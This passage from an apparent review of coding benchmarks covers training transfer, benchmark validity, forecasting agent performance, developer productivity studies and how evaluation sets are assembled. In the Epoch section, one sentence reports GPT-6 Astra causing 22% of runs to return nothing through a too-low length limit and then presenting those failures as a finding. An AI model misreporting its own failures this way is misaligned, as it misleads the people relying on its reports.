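| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6 | 39.6 |

The original 32B model could write most of these methods when asked directly, but it rarely succeeded when working through the agent program. Training raised its agent score by 31 points, almost as much as on SWE-bench. With 75 steps, the trained model reached 63.5%, about what either model scored when asked directly. The team didn't test the original model with 75 steps, so it might have reached a similar score too.

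This experiment complicates the paper's conclusion that nothing transfers. Skill from fixing issues did help the model write methods, but only when it still had to search files and submit edits. Developers who use such an agent benefit from this, but it isn't an improvement in writing code. The SWE-bench score can't separate skill at writing code from skill at searching files and submitting edits.

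A training experiment points the same way. *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to imitate 500 recordings of a stronger model finding a function from its description and adding a comment to it. The model's SWE-bench Verified score rose from 1.8% to 12.8%, slightly higher than the 10.6% it reached after training on 491 recordings of issue fixes. When the recordings contained no file edits, the benefit fell sharply. Training on self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench barely helped with issue fixing, even when the problems were placed in a dummy repository. This is a reason to doubt that training on HumanEval-style exercises would improve work in real projects, though the last two comparisons used only 50 easy SWE-bench tasks.

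Format can't explain every failure to transfer. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) kept the same agent but asked models to write tests that reproduce a reported bug. R2EGym-32B solved 3.3% of these tasks, down from 9.4% for the original model. The 32B model trained on SWE-smith, a set of artificial bugs, rose to 13.8%. Both models improved slightly at building whole libraries. Training for SWE-bench can therefore help or hurt other agent work, depending on the training data.

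### Training on Django itself

Shibaev and colleagues then trained two models on their own 3,180 Django methods, one kind of task at a time. The changes are again in percentage points.

| Model and training task | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, generation | +7.0 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| 32B, completion | +2.0 | +14.5 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| 32B, repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | +8.9 | −2.6 |
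| 7B, generation | +5.3 | −0.8 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| 7B, completion | −33.2 | +13.1 | −16.4 | −0.3 |
| 7B, repair | +2.8 | +0.3 | +23.1 | −0.3 |

After training on thousands of Django methods, every model improved at the task it trained on. On other tasks in the same codebase, scores fell in 13 of 18 comparisons and rose in 5. Similarly, Xie and colleagues found that taking the training examples from SWE-bench's own 12 projects gave no extra gain on SWE-bench.

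Repair is a partial exception. Training on it improved the larger model's generation by 5.0 points, compared with 7.0 points from training on generation itself. A repaired method has the same output format as a generated one, whereas a completion starts mid-method. The 7B model trained on completion learned the completion format so thoroughly that it lost 33 points on generation.

The team used a standard training recipe and didn't try to find the best settings. They also never trained one model on all three tasks together, which would have shown whether narrow training caused the losses. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig's experiments suggest that it did. Their 7B model solved 11.0% of SWE-bench Verified after imitating 493 recordings of general programming and issue fixing. Adding 211 recordings of test writing and library building raised that to 17.0%.

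Training a model on a narrow task doesn't always greatly reduce its performance on other tasks. *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026) found that after three stages of translation training, the model's SWE-bench Verified score fell from 72.4% to 70.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen's *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026). They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks that experts had written for their company, Surge AI. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing checks instead of training it to imitate recorded answers. Scores rose on all six outside benchmarks they tried, including from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 67.4% to 82.0% on a set of command-line tasks. Four of the benchmarks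 came out after the company had collected its tasks.

Mehta and colleagues ran each test once. All six benchmarks involve agents, so the study doesn't show whether the model also got better at tasks such as completing a method. But its result fits the Django study, where DeepSWE-Preview, which was also trained by reinforcement learning alone, was the only one of the seven models with more gains than losses on the other tests. The training method may not be the reason, because DeepSWE-Preview was built on a different original model from the other six.

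Training on SWE-bench-style tasks can raise HumanEval scores. In *daVinci-Env* (2026), it raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 61.4% to 90.5%, and that of a 72-billion-parameter one from 66.8% to 76.3%. A gain in general ability alone doesn't easily explain why the smaller model finished 14 points ahead of the larger one. Practice at producing answers in the expected form could be part of the reason.

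### Why training for a benchmark weakens its score

Shibaev and colleagues define general coding capability as whatever makes models' scores on diverse programming tasks rise and fall together. They argue that optimising for one benchmark opens a "meaning gap" between its score and that general ability. A simple statistical model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's benchmark score is its general ability plus a skill that helps only on the benchmark, and its score on other work is the same general ability plus a skill specific to that work. If the three vary independently between models, with variances G, B and W, the correlation between the two scores is

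r = G / √((G + B)(G + W))

because the general ability is all that the scores share. With G = 1 and B = W = 0.25, the correlation is 0.8. If some developers then train hard for the benchmark and others don't, benchmark-specific skill varies more. Raising B to 1 lowers the correlation to 0.63, although no model has become worse at anything.

If every developer's training added the same number of points, B wouldn't change and the ranking would be as good as before. Unequal gains make the ranking worse, and the gains among the seven models ranged from 13 to 33 points.

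Shibaev and colleagues accept that benchmarks still separate models that are far apart in ability, such as small open models and the leading commercial ones. The same formula explains why, since the correlation is 0.94 when G is 9 instead of 1, even with B at 1. They consider benchmarks unreliable for choosing between models with similar scores, or between versions trained for one task, which is also when a developer most needs help choosing.

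The size of these effects in today's leading models is uncertain. The training experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one Python project whose code was probably in their training data. But the uneven scores of the eight commercial models suggest that larger models have the problem too. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found similar unevenness in newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 16% of its questions about codebases correctly, against 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet did slightly better at refactoring, 34% to 32%. Each company's model ran in its own agent program, which may have contributed to the difference.

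### What a coding benchmark is supposed to measure

Psychologists face the same difficulty with intelligence, which they can't observe directly and must infer from test results. They call such a quality a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is said to measure. Shibaev and colleagues argue that a few benchmarks lack construct validity as a measure of general coding capability.

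One kind of evidence for construct validity in the 2026 review by Berndt and colleagues is convergent validity, which means that different measures of one construct agree. The Django results count against convergent validity, because SWE-bench, LiveCodeBench and completion can't all be good measures of one ability if they rank two models in opposite orders.

A benchmark has content validity if its tasks cover everything it is meant to measure. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) compared the reference solutions of 2,487 tasks and found that benchmarks with the same label can contain different kinds of work. For example, FeatBench and FeatureBench are both presented as tests of adding features, but FeatBench's tasks involve changing existing functions, while FeatureBench's mostly involve restoring code that its makers removed.

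A test also needs discriminant validity, which means it measures only what it is meant to measure. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model's score partly reflects its agent program. On one set of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 79.8%, depending on the program. Finally, a test has predictive validity if its scores predict results that matter outside the test. Developers choosing a model care most about this kind of validity.

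Berndt and colleagues examined what eight of the nine benchmarks from recent model reports were meant to measure, leaving out one with too little documentation. They found an explicit statement for only two. They had to infer the rest from the tasks, and arrived at labels as broad as "software development capability". Seven of the eight report the share of tasks passed, and two of those also grade qualities such as maintainability against a checklist. Only two of the seven benchmarks whose task data the reviewers could examine record each task's difficulty, so it is hard to tell whether a lower score on one benchmark reflects weaker skills or harder tasks.

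The review doesn't show that any of these benchmarks is invalid. One author extracted the constructs, with help from a language model, and the team didn't systematically check what validation the benchmarks' makers had done. A benchmark can predict project work well without a stated construct. The missing definitions matter more for making claims about general coding ability than for estimating how often an agent will fix a developer's bug.

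### Would better benchmarks arrive anyway?

Shibaev and colleagues discuss three objections to their call for more varied testing. One is that thorough benchmarking costs too much, so researchers should instead run controlled experiments on how their methods work. Another is that reading a model's failures reveals more than any score. They agree that both approaches are useful but think developers still need numbers to compare models.

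The third is that the field corrects itself, as when SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench addressed HumanEval's narrow tasks and contamination. Shibaev and colleagues reply that this correction is slow. Researchers reported leaked answers and weak tests in SWE-bench in 2024, but Shibaev and colleagues say it was still the most popular benchmark for software engineering in August 2026. They also expect a new benchmark to become a training target in turn.

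Recent model reports partly support the objection. Berndt and colleagues found nine benchmarks in these reports, and neither HumanEval nor SWE-bench Verified was among them, so the leading companies have replaced both faster than the reply suggests. One replacement, SWE Atlas, covers code questions, test writing and refactoring. But three of the nine benchmarks are versions of SWE-bench, and none of the nine tests whether a model can complete a half-written method, the task on which the two Qwen models' ranking reversed.

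Shibaev and colleagues recommend suites with many kinds of task for research on small models. For the leading models, they recommend open-ended trials, such as programming contests between teams with different assistants. They think a company that adapts a model to its private code should have its developers try the model on the work they want it to do.

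## Whether benchmark scores forecast agent performance and developers' experience

Researchers can test a benchmark's predictive validity directly by comparing its scores with an outcome measured later or in another setting, such as how well a model fixes bugs after more training or how quickly programmers work with its help. Few have done this for coding benchmarks. The correlations they found range from above 0.8 to below zero and depend heavily on which models they compared.

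### Which base model will make the best agent?

Companies usually build a coding agent by training a base model further to follow instructions and use tools. This training is expensive, so a company with several base models would like to know early which one to train. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at NVIDIA, examined which test scores help with this choice. It took ten publicly released base models, including Kimi K2 and versions of DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3, and compared each one's scores on short coding tests with the SWE-bench Verified score of the finished model built from it. The finished models scored from 38.8% to 80.6%.

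Running the base models as agents would be simpler, but most can't operate the agent software. The team tried six on SWE-bench Verified, and five solved no tasks. The sixth, from the Qwen 3.5 family, solved 20.2%, although its finished version ranked only fourth among the six finished models.

The next table gives the rank correlation between each base-model score and the finished models' scores on two agent benchmarks, with approximate 95% confidence intervals for SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues designed the tests in the last three rows.

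| Test of the base model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −0.39 (−0.82 to 0.31) | −0.57 |
| MBPP | 0.09 (−0.57 to 0.68) | 0.04 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.46 (−0.25 to 0.84) | 0.38 |
| CRUXEval, working out a program's input | 0.39 (−0.31 to 0.82) | 0.20 |
| CRUXEval, working out a program's output | 0.76 (0.25 to 0.94) | 0.52 |
| RepoBench, completing code that uses other files | 0.83 (0.42 to 0.96) | 0.51 |
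| Probability of the decisive action | 0.96 (0.85 to 0.99) | 0.83 |
| Choice among four actions | 0.87 (0.52 to 0.97) | 0.80 |
| Success in 32 attempts from the decisive step | 0.95 (0.80 to 0.99) | 0.93 |

HumanEval did worst. Base models with higher scores tended to become slightly weaker agents, but ten models are too few to show that this tendency is real. To find the interval for a correlation r from m models, one converts it to

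z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

which has a standard error of about 1/√(m − 3). For HumanEval, z is −0.42 and the standard error is 0.38, so the interval for z runs from −1.16 to 0.32. Converting back gives −0.82 to 0.31. Halving the width of the interval for z would take 31 models. The data are therefore consistent with HumanEval having no relation to later performance, or a weak positive one, but they do rule out a strong positive one.

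This tests forecasting across a stage of training, so it doesn't show how well a finished model's HumanEval score predicts that model's performance as an agent. The ten finished models also come from several companies with different training methods, which could hide a real connection between base and finished models. To check this, the team gave three of the base models identical further training. Their scores of 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% put them in the same order as the public versions, but three models would match a given order by chance one time in six.

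### Testing a model at the decisive step

The three new tests start each task near its end, so they can be used with base models that can't operate an agent program. Yu and colleagues recorded stronger agents, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completing coding tasks. They replayed each recording and ran the task's tests after different edits to find the first edit after which the tests passed, which they call the decisive step. The base model receives a record of everything that happened before that step.

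One test measures how probable the base model considers the stronger agent's decisive action. The score is the number of bits needed to encode the action, divided by its length in bytes:

score = −log₂(probability of the action) / (length in bytes)

If a model gives a 100-byte action a probability of 1 in 1,024, the action takes 10 bits to encode, and the score is 0.1 bits per byte. Lower scores are better. The Qwen 3.5 model scored 0.092, and the smallest Nemotron scored 0.149. The score excludes the fixed formatting around a tool call because a base model may assign that formatting a low probability without being any worse at programming.

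A model could give nearly the same probability to a correct edit and to one with a fatal typing error. The second test therefore has the model choose among four actions, of which only the recorded one passes the tests. In the third, the model takes over at the decisive step and tries to finish the task, and any solution that passes the tests counts.

All three forecast the order of the finished models well, even when the recordings came from DeepSWE, a separate benchmark. Their correlations on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, ranged from 0.93 to 0.98. These results make HumanEval's failure more informative, because they show that the ten base models differed in ways a test could detect before the expensive training.

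The exact figures deserve less trust. Yu and colleagues compared several versions of each test on the same ten models, and the correlations varied. For example, counting every step of the recordings instead of just the decisive one lowered the first test's correlation from 0.96 to 0.92. They call all the coefficients indicative.

### Scores bunched near the top

Yu and colleagues think HumanEval and MBPP failed as predictors partly because the base models' scores were too close together. The ten base models scored between 67.2% and 86.0% on MBPP, a range of 19 points, while the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified had a range of 42 points.

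An easy test shrinks the differences between models' scores. The weakest and strongest finished models solve 38.8% and 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified. On a test easy enough to multiply each model's odds of solving a problem by 20, the weaker model's odds would rise from 0.63 to 12.7, so it would solve 92.7% of the problems, and the stronger model would solve 98.8%. The gap would shrink from 42 points to 6, with the other eight models in between. If the test had 164 problems, neighbouring models would be about one problem apart, which is less than the standard error of either score. The strongest models now solve nearly all of HumanEval, so roughly the same is true of their scores on it.

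One of the team's own tests showed a milder version of this ceiling. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the test that lets a model take over correlated at 0.988 with the finished models' scores when each model got 16 attempts. With 32 attempts, the best success rate reached 83.7%, two models tied, and the correlation fell to 0.906. Making the test easier seems to have made it slightly less useful, though a change this small could be chance.

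Bunching can't fully explain the results, however. RepoBench scores were packed into an even narrower range, from 73.2% to 82.8%, yet they ranked the models better than the other five existing tests did. How well a test ranks models depends on how large the true differences between them are compared with the random error in their scores. That error depends on the number of problems as well as on the score itself.

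We can estimate how much random error could lower the correlation for MBPP. Ten scores spread evenly over 19 points have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Even if MBPP had only 164 problems, each score's standard error would be about 3.3 points, and the scores' reliability would be 1 − 3.3²/6², or 0.70. Random error would then lower a perfect correlation to √0.70, about 0.84, still far above the observed 0.09. For HumanEval, random error could weaken a positive correlation but wouldn't normally make it negative.

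The content of the tests probably matters too. RepoBench requires a model to use code from elsewhere in a project, and the more predictive half of CRUXEval requires it to follow what a program does when it runs. A coding agent needs both skills to fix a bug. Some base models may also have seen more HumanEval-style exercises in training than others, which would raise their scores without making them better agents, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

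### Do better scores make programmers faster?

A model can write correct code and still be of little help to the person using it. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured that help directly, with models that are now long out of date. They gave 243 participants, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. Some participants worked alone, and the others used one of seven models, which either suggested code as the participant typed or answered questions in a chat window. The 17 tasks included HumanEval problems, exercises in rearranging data, and changes to existing code. The models didn't see the task description unless the participant typed it in.

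Participants without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with a version of GPT-3.5 were 78 seconds faster, compared with 64 seconds for CodeLLaMa 34B and 60 seconds for GPT-4o. Those with CodeLLaMa 7B, which had the lowest benchmark scores, were 10 seconds slower. Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant, and no model clearly increased the number of tasks people completed. People generally worked faster with models that had better benchmark scores, but larger differences in scores didn't consistently bring larger gains in speed.

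| Chat models compared | Relative lead on HumanEval | Time saved per task (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMa 34B over CodeLLaMa 7B | 19% | 22.8% (2.8 to 38.7) |
| GPT-3.5 over CodeLLaMa 34B | 85% | 8.3% (−11.2 to 24.6) |

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores may stop making a practical difference. The table only weakly supports this, because both intervals are wide and they overlap for savings from 2.8% to 24.6%. Each model had only about 25 to 35 users, and programmers differ greatly in speed. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-3.5, but the team added GPT-4o after its release, so they didn't assign its users at random alongside the others.

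The kind of task seemed to matter as well. Programmers who had a model spent 26% less time rearranging data and 17% less time changing existing code, but 11% more time on the algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval. The team calls these differences suggestive. If the differences are real, HumanEval tests models on the kind of work where they helped these programmers least.

Participants' opinions of the models poorly predicted how much time the models saved them. They accepted 5% of the suggestions from CodeLLaMa 34B and 9% of those from CodeLLaMa 7B. They also rated the larger model as less helpful (3.3 against 4.2 out of 10), even though people using it worked faster. Many complained that the larger model's suggestions ignored the surrounding code. Its chat version took about 10 seconds to answer, twice as long as the others.

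### Which suggestion do developers accept?

Measuring developers' speed takes a controlled experiment, but their preferences can be collected wherever they use a model. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) released a free add-on for the code editor Visual Studio Code that shows two models' suggestions, one above the other in random order. Accepting a suggestion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

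To turn the votes into a ranking, they gave each model a strength β such that the chance of model i beating model j is

p = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

Two models with equal strengths each win half the time. A difference of 0.2 means that the stronger one wins 55% of the time.

The resulting ranking was almost uncorrelated with the rankings on LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, three benchmarks that score answers automatically (rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10). It agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, with a correlation of 0.48 for all questions and 0.62 for coding questions. Chi and colleagues didn't include HumanEval, so their result is only indirect evidence about it, based on similar tests.

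They attribute the disagreement to the work developers actually do. Only 18% of it was algorithm design, the main subject of many benchmarks. When they compared algorithm design with building websites and the systems behind them, 31% of the win rates between pairs of models shifted by more than about 17 points. Only 7% shifted that much when they compared Python with other languages. This fits the Django results, where models ranked differently depending on the kind of task, even within one project and one language.

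But the developers also voted on something other than correctness. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, too soon for much testing, and fewer than one suggestion in a hundred led to a vote. Mozannar and colleagues found that people can prefer a model that helps them less, so a ranking by votes may not forecast productivity any better than a benchmark does. Chatbot Arena's rankings may agree more closely with these votes partly because voters in both prefer certain styles of code or answer.

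Chat models also had to fill a gap in the middle of a file, a format unfamiliar to them. Llama 3.1 70B solved 7% of the problems in a fill-in version of HumanEval before the team improved the instructions and 49% afterwards. Most of the earlier errors were in formatting. The unfamiliar format may still have lowered some models' ranks, though DeepSeek Coder's rank changed little when the team made it use the chat format too.

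The correlations are very uncertain. With ten models, the interval for the correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, and the one for 0.62 from about 0 to 0.9. The models were also so close in strength that Chi and colleagues placed five of the ten in a single tier. The order within that tier means little, so even a perfect benchmark would have had trouble matching the ranking.

### A near tie on an index and a 17-point gap at work

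Averaging scores from many benchmarks removes some of the noise and quirks of each one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number per model. Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results against the standard it expects of employees.

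In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that, on Epoch's own work, Fable met 82% of the standard on average and Astra met 65%. None of the six models tested met it in full.

A month earlier, the predecessors of these models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had both scored 65% on the same kind of work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The score is the percentage of items on a grading list that the output satisfies, and it can hide serious errors. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

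The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If November's was about as small, and the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a standard error of 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be larger than chance usually produces, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 32 points. Much of the work also isn't programming, and models generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding. The result is therefore better evidence of how much an overall index can miss than of how models perform on software.

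An overall index can also miss differences in software performance. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed by 164 to 167 when Lee counted only software benchmarks in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The newer Astra seems to have a similar profile, since Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first across tasks from eleven fields in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* but described it as bad at software engineering.

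### A common factor in the scores

Despite these mismatches, models that do well on one test strongly tend to do well on others. In 1904, Spearman found a similar pattern in schoolchildren's marks and explained it with a common factor, a general ability that contributes to every result. Shibaev and colleagues define general coding capability in much the same way.

The study of base models gives good evidence of such a factor. Among the ten finished models, scores on SWE-bench Verified have a rank correlation of 0.96 with scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and 0.83 with scores on Terminal-Bench, whose command-line tasks are quite different from fixing reported issues. The factor also seems to extend beyond code. Yu and colleagues ran the base models on APTBench, a set of questions drawn from agents' work. The average score on its questions about research tasks correlated at 0.90 with later performance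 on SWE-bench Verified, slightly higher than the 0.88 for its questions about software.

The software questions also show that a badly flawed test can still benefit from a common factor. The team checked 1,682 of them and found that in 43% the official answer was either wrong or not the only correct one. One question listed the same sentence as both A and C, but only A was marked correct. Average scores still put the models in nearly the right order, presumably because stronger models did better on the sound questions and no group of models gained much from the faulty ones. A high correlation is therefore useful for forecasting, but it is poor evidence that a test measures what its name suggests.

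Scores could share a common factor simply because larger and newer models tend to be better at most things. A particular test may also fail to reflect that factor, as HumanEval evidently did among these ten base models, even though their later scores differed widely.

### Why both can be true

Suppose each score is a model's general ability plus or minus a few points specific to the test. In this invented example, four models differ widely in general ability and four others have the same general ability.

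| Model | General ability | Benchmark | Project work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| B | 35 | 32 | 37 |
| C | 50 | 53 | 47 |
| D | 65 | 64 | 69 |
| E | 80 | 84 | 81 |
| F | 80 | 82 | 76 |
| G | 80 | 79 | 83 |
| H | 80 | 77 | 79 |

Models A to D have the same ranks on both measures. Among E to H, the rank differences are 1, 2, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 10. For all eight models, rho is 1 − 6 × 10 / (8 × 63), or 0.88. For the last four alone, it is 1 − 6 × 10 / (4 × 15), or 0. The benchmark is equally accurate in both cases, with errors of at most four points. The correlation disappears because the last four models do not differ in general ability, an effect called restriction of range.

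The formula for the correlation between two tests that share only general ability shows the same effect. If each test adds its own variation with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is 0.94 when the standard deviation of general ability across models is 20 points and 0.26 when it is 3 points.

Real scores behave similarly. Across all ten finished models in the study by Yu and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench scores have a rank correlation of 0.83. Removing the top three models and the bottom one leaves six, with SWE-bench Verified scores between 52% and 71%, and the correlation falls to 0.20. Six models give only a very rough estimate, but one would expect the correlation to fall.

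This explains how HumanEval scores could agree so well with round-trip correctness among models of very different ability, while newer benchmarks failed to match developers' votes on ten good models. It doesn't explain every reversal, since the two Qwen models whose order reversed on Django had scored far apart on both public benchmarks.

A low correlation among similar models doesn't always lead to a much worse choice. In the invented example, a team that picks model E for its benchmark score gets 81 points on project work instead of the 83 it would get from model G. The loss is small because the variation specific to each test is small. In practice, the loss can be much larger. Kimi K2 Thinking scores 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified and Nemotron Ultra scores 70.7%, but on Terminal-Bench Kimi scores 34.8% and Nemotron scores 53.9%. Differences in how their makers ran the tests may explain some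 of that gap, but a team that chose Kimi for command-line work because of its 0.6-point lead could lose as much as 19 points.

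## How the evaluation sets were assembled and what each choice does to the score

A team can lower the risk of such a mistake by testing models on tasks from its own software, but the scores will depend on how it builds those tasks. The earlier studies used quite different methods to build theirs.

| Test set | Contents | Source of the descriptions | What decides that an answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
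| Round-trip study | 5,961 passages, 58 projects | The tested model | The project's tests |
| DomainEval | 2,454 functions, 91 projects | Qwen2-72B | The project's tests |
| DomainCodeBench | 2,400 functions, 12 domains | Developers | Similarity to the original code |
| RealisticCodeBench | 376 tasks before translation | The research team | Tests by GPT-4o, corrected by programmers |
| Rahman and colleagues' classes | 400 classes | The original docstrings | Tests from the program Pynguin |
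| CoderEval | 460 functions, 53 projects | Engineers | Unit tests, some of them new |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 issues, 12 projects | The reported issues | The developers' tests |
| SWEE-Bench | 885 issues, 366 projects | The reported issues | The developers' tests |
| SWA-Bench | 535 issues, 44 projects | The reported issues | The developers' tests |
| SWE-bench-Live | 1,319 issues, 93 projects | The reported issues | The developers' tests |
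| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 issues, 41 projects | Issues with added requirements | The developers' tests |
| Django study | 359 methods, 1 project | DeepSeek-R1 | Django's tests |

Some of these choices can change a score by about 20 points, more than the gap between most models a team would seriously compare.

### Choosing the projects

Teams often look for "popular" projects, which can mean 100 GitHub stars or 10,000. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) had to define the word because their system builds a test set from a written specification. One specification called for bugs from popular, actively maintained Java projects with a substantial history. A language model turned this into search rules, including at least 100 stars, at least 1,000 commits and some activity in the past year. A second model approved the rules, and agents then searched GitHub for matching bugs and built a runnable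 task from each.

The resulting 50 bugs come from 31 projects with a median of 141 stars. Defects4J, an older and widely used set of Java bugs, has 17 projects with a median of 1,391 stars. The new bugs also need larger fixes (a median of 13 lines, compared with 6 in Defects4J), which probably makes them harder. When Bouzenia and Pradel ran a repair agent on their set, the median fix was 8 lines for the bugs it solved and 25 for those it didn't.

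Famous projects might raise scores because models have seen more of their code, though Vergopoulos and colleagues found no clear link between a project's stars and models' success.

Requiring a good test suite more clearly affects what kind of software ends up in the set. *CodeBenchGen* compared several benchmarks with a sample of 10,000 Python files from GitHub. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two machine-learning libraries, were the third and fourth most common external libraries in the sample, but neither appears in SWE-bench. SWE-bench's projects also have at least 185 contributors each, so they provide little evidence about software that one or two people maintain.

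Leaving a library out of an evaluation set can change which model scores highest. On CodeBenchGen's tasks, GPT-4 scored well above DeepSeekCoder 33B on code that uses scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, but slightly below it on code that uses requests, a library for fetching web pages.

### Getting the code to run

Four studies show how often language models can get a project running without help. *DI-BENCH* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o to list the libraries a project needs, then ran the project's tests. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) had agents write a complete setup script, and left out projects that a simple fixed script could install. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a memory of past setup problems and their solutions. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) introduced Graph2Env,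 an agent that keeps a record of which requirements it has met, and compared it with other systems on 200 fairly difficult Python projects.

| Date | System | Projects | Meaning of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | Smaller Python projects | All tests pass | 42.9% |
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | Smaller Rust projects | All tests pass | 11.2% |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o agent | 329 in Python | No missing imports | 6.7% |
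| March 2025 | GPT-4o agent | 665 in Java or Kotlin | The code compiles | 29.5% |
| June 2026 | EnvPilot | 112 in nine languages | A language model judges the test run | 75.0% |
| September 2026 | Graph2Env | 200 in Python | The test files load | 81.0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Code | 200 in Python | The test files load | 71.5% |
| September 2026 | Repo2Run | 200 in Python | The test files load | 42.5% |

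Setup has clearly improved since 2025, when SetUpAgent succeeded on only 22 to 29% of its candidates, but the rates above aren't directly comparable. The choice of projects makes a large difference. *HerAgent* (2026) reports that Repo2Run set up 109 of 122 other projects (89%), against 42.5% here, though the models and numbers of attempts also differed. On a third collection of 50 projects, *HerAgent*'s own system set up 41, compared with 33 for an older agent.

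The definition of success also affects the score. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) notes that, under Repo2Run's definition, a setup succeeds once the tests load, even if none of them can run. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025) is stricter and counts tests that fail before setup and pass afterwards. When Pan and colleagues measured the average share of a project's tests that passed, scores fell from 81.0% to 59.3% for Graph2Env, from 71.5% to 50.3% for Claude Code and from 42.5% to 34.7% for Repo2Run.

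Projects that are hard to install therefore tend to drop out of automatically built sets. Of the tests that failed in Graph2Env's working environments, 56% stopped with an error that mainly occurs when a service such as a database isn't running. Large projects are also harder to install. When GPT-4o saw only the import statements, the tests passed in 36.7% of Zhang and colleagues' smaller Python projects and 18.0% of the larger ones. Since agents on SWE-bench-Live also fixed fewer issues in large projects, leaving them out probably raises average scores. Checking this directly would require getting the missing projects to run.

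In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026) started with 252 popular Python projects and installed their dependencies with pipreqs, a simple tool that reads import statements. They kept only functions with at least half their lines covered by tests, which left 12 projects. A better setup tool would probably have saved many more, since pipreqs got the tests to load in only 10% of Pan and colleagues' projects.

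*CodeBenchGen* avoids installation by having GPT-4 rewrite a piece of code so that it runs alone. GPT-4 replaces connections to outside services with stand-ins, and missing files with strings of text. It then writes tests and corrects its work until the reference code passes them. This produced 1,931 tasks from 4,079 pieces of code and kept 367 of the 408 repositories. But the stand-ins are part of the prompt, so the tested model doesn't have to navigate a real project, which probably makes the tasks easier than the originals.

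A task that works on one machine can still fail on another. BenchMeUp built 198 tasks from 332 candidates and reran each task in a clean environment. At first, 108 of the 198 failed this check at some stage, most often because the build relied on something the agent had left behind. Correct answers would fail on such a task, which would lower every model's score. Bouzenia and Pradel also gave the same specifications to Codex, a general coding agent from OpenAI. Only 10 of Codex's 200 tasks met all their criteria, compared with 180 of BenchMeUp's 198.

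### Choosing the code to remove

Many test sets leave out easy tasks. In *AutoCodeBench*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects scores. They had DeepSeek-V3 turn code from GitHub into self-contained solutions, then write test inputs and a problem description for each. They ran the solutions to get the correct outputs. A weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, then attempted every problem ten times, and they dropped those it solved every time. Finally, DeepSeek-R1 looked for faulty problems, such as those whose tests check something the description doesn't mention. The table shows pass@1 in percent for a sample of 3,600 problems.

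| Model | Before filtering | After dropping easy problems | After also dropping faulty ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9 | 28.7 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1 | 25.7 | 31.6 |
| o3 | 46.4 | 28.1 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9 | 17.1 | 22.0 |

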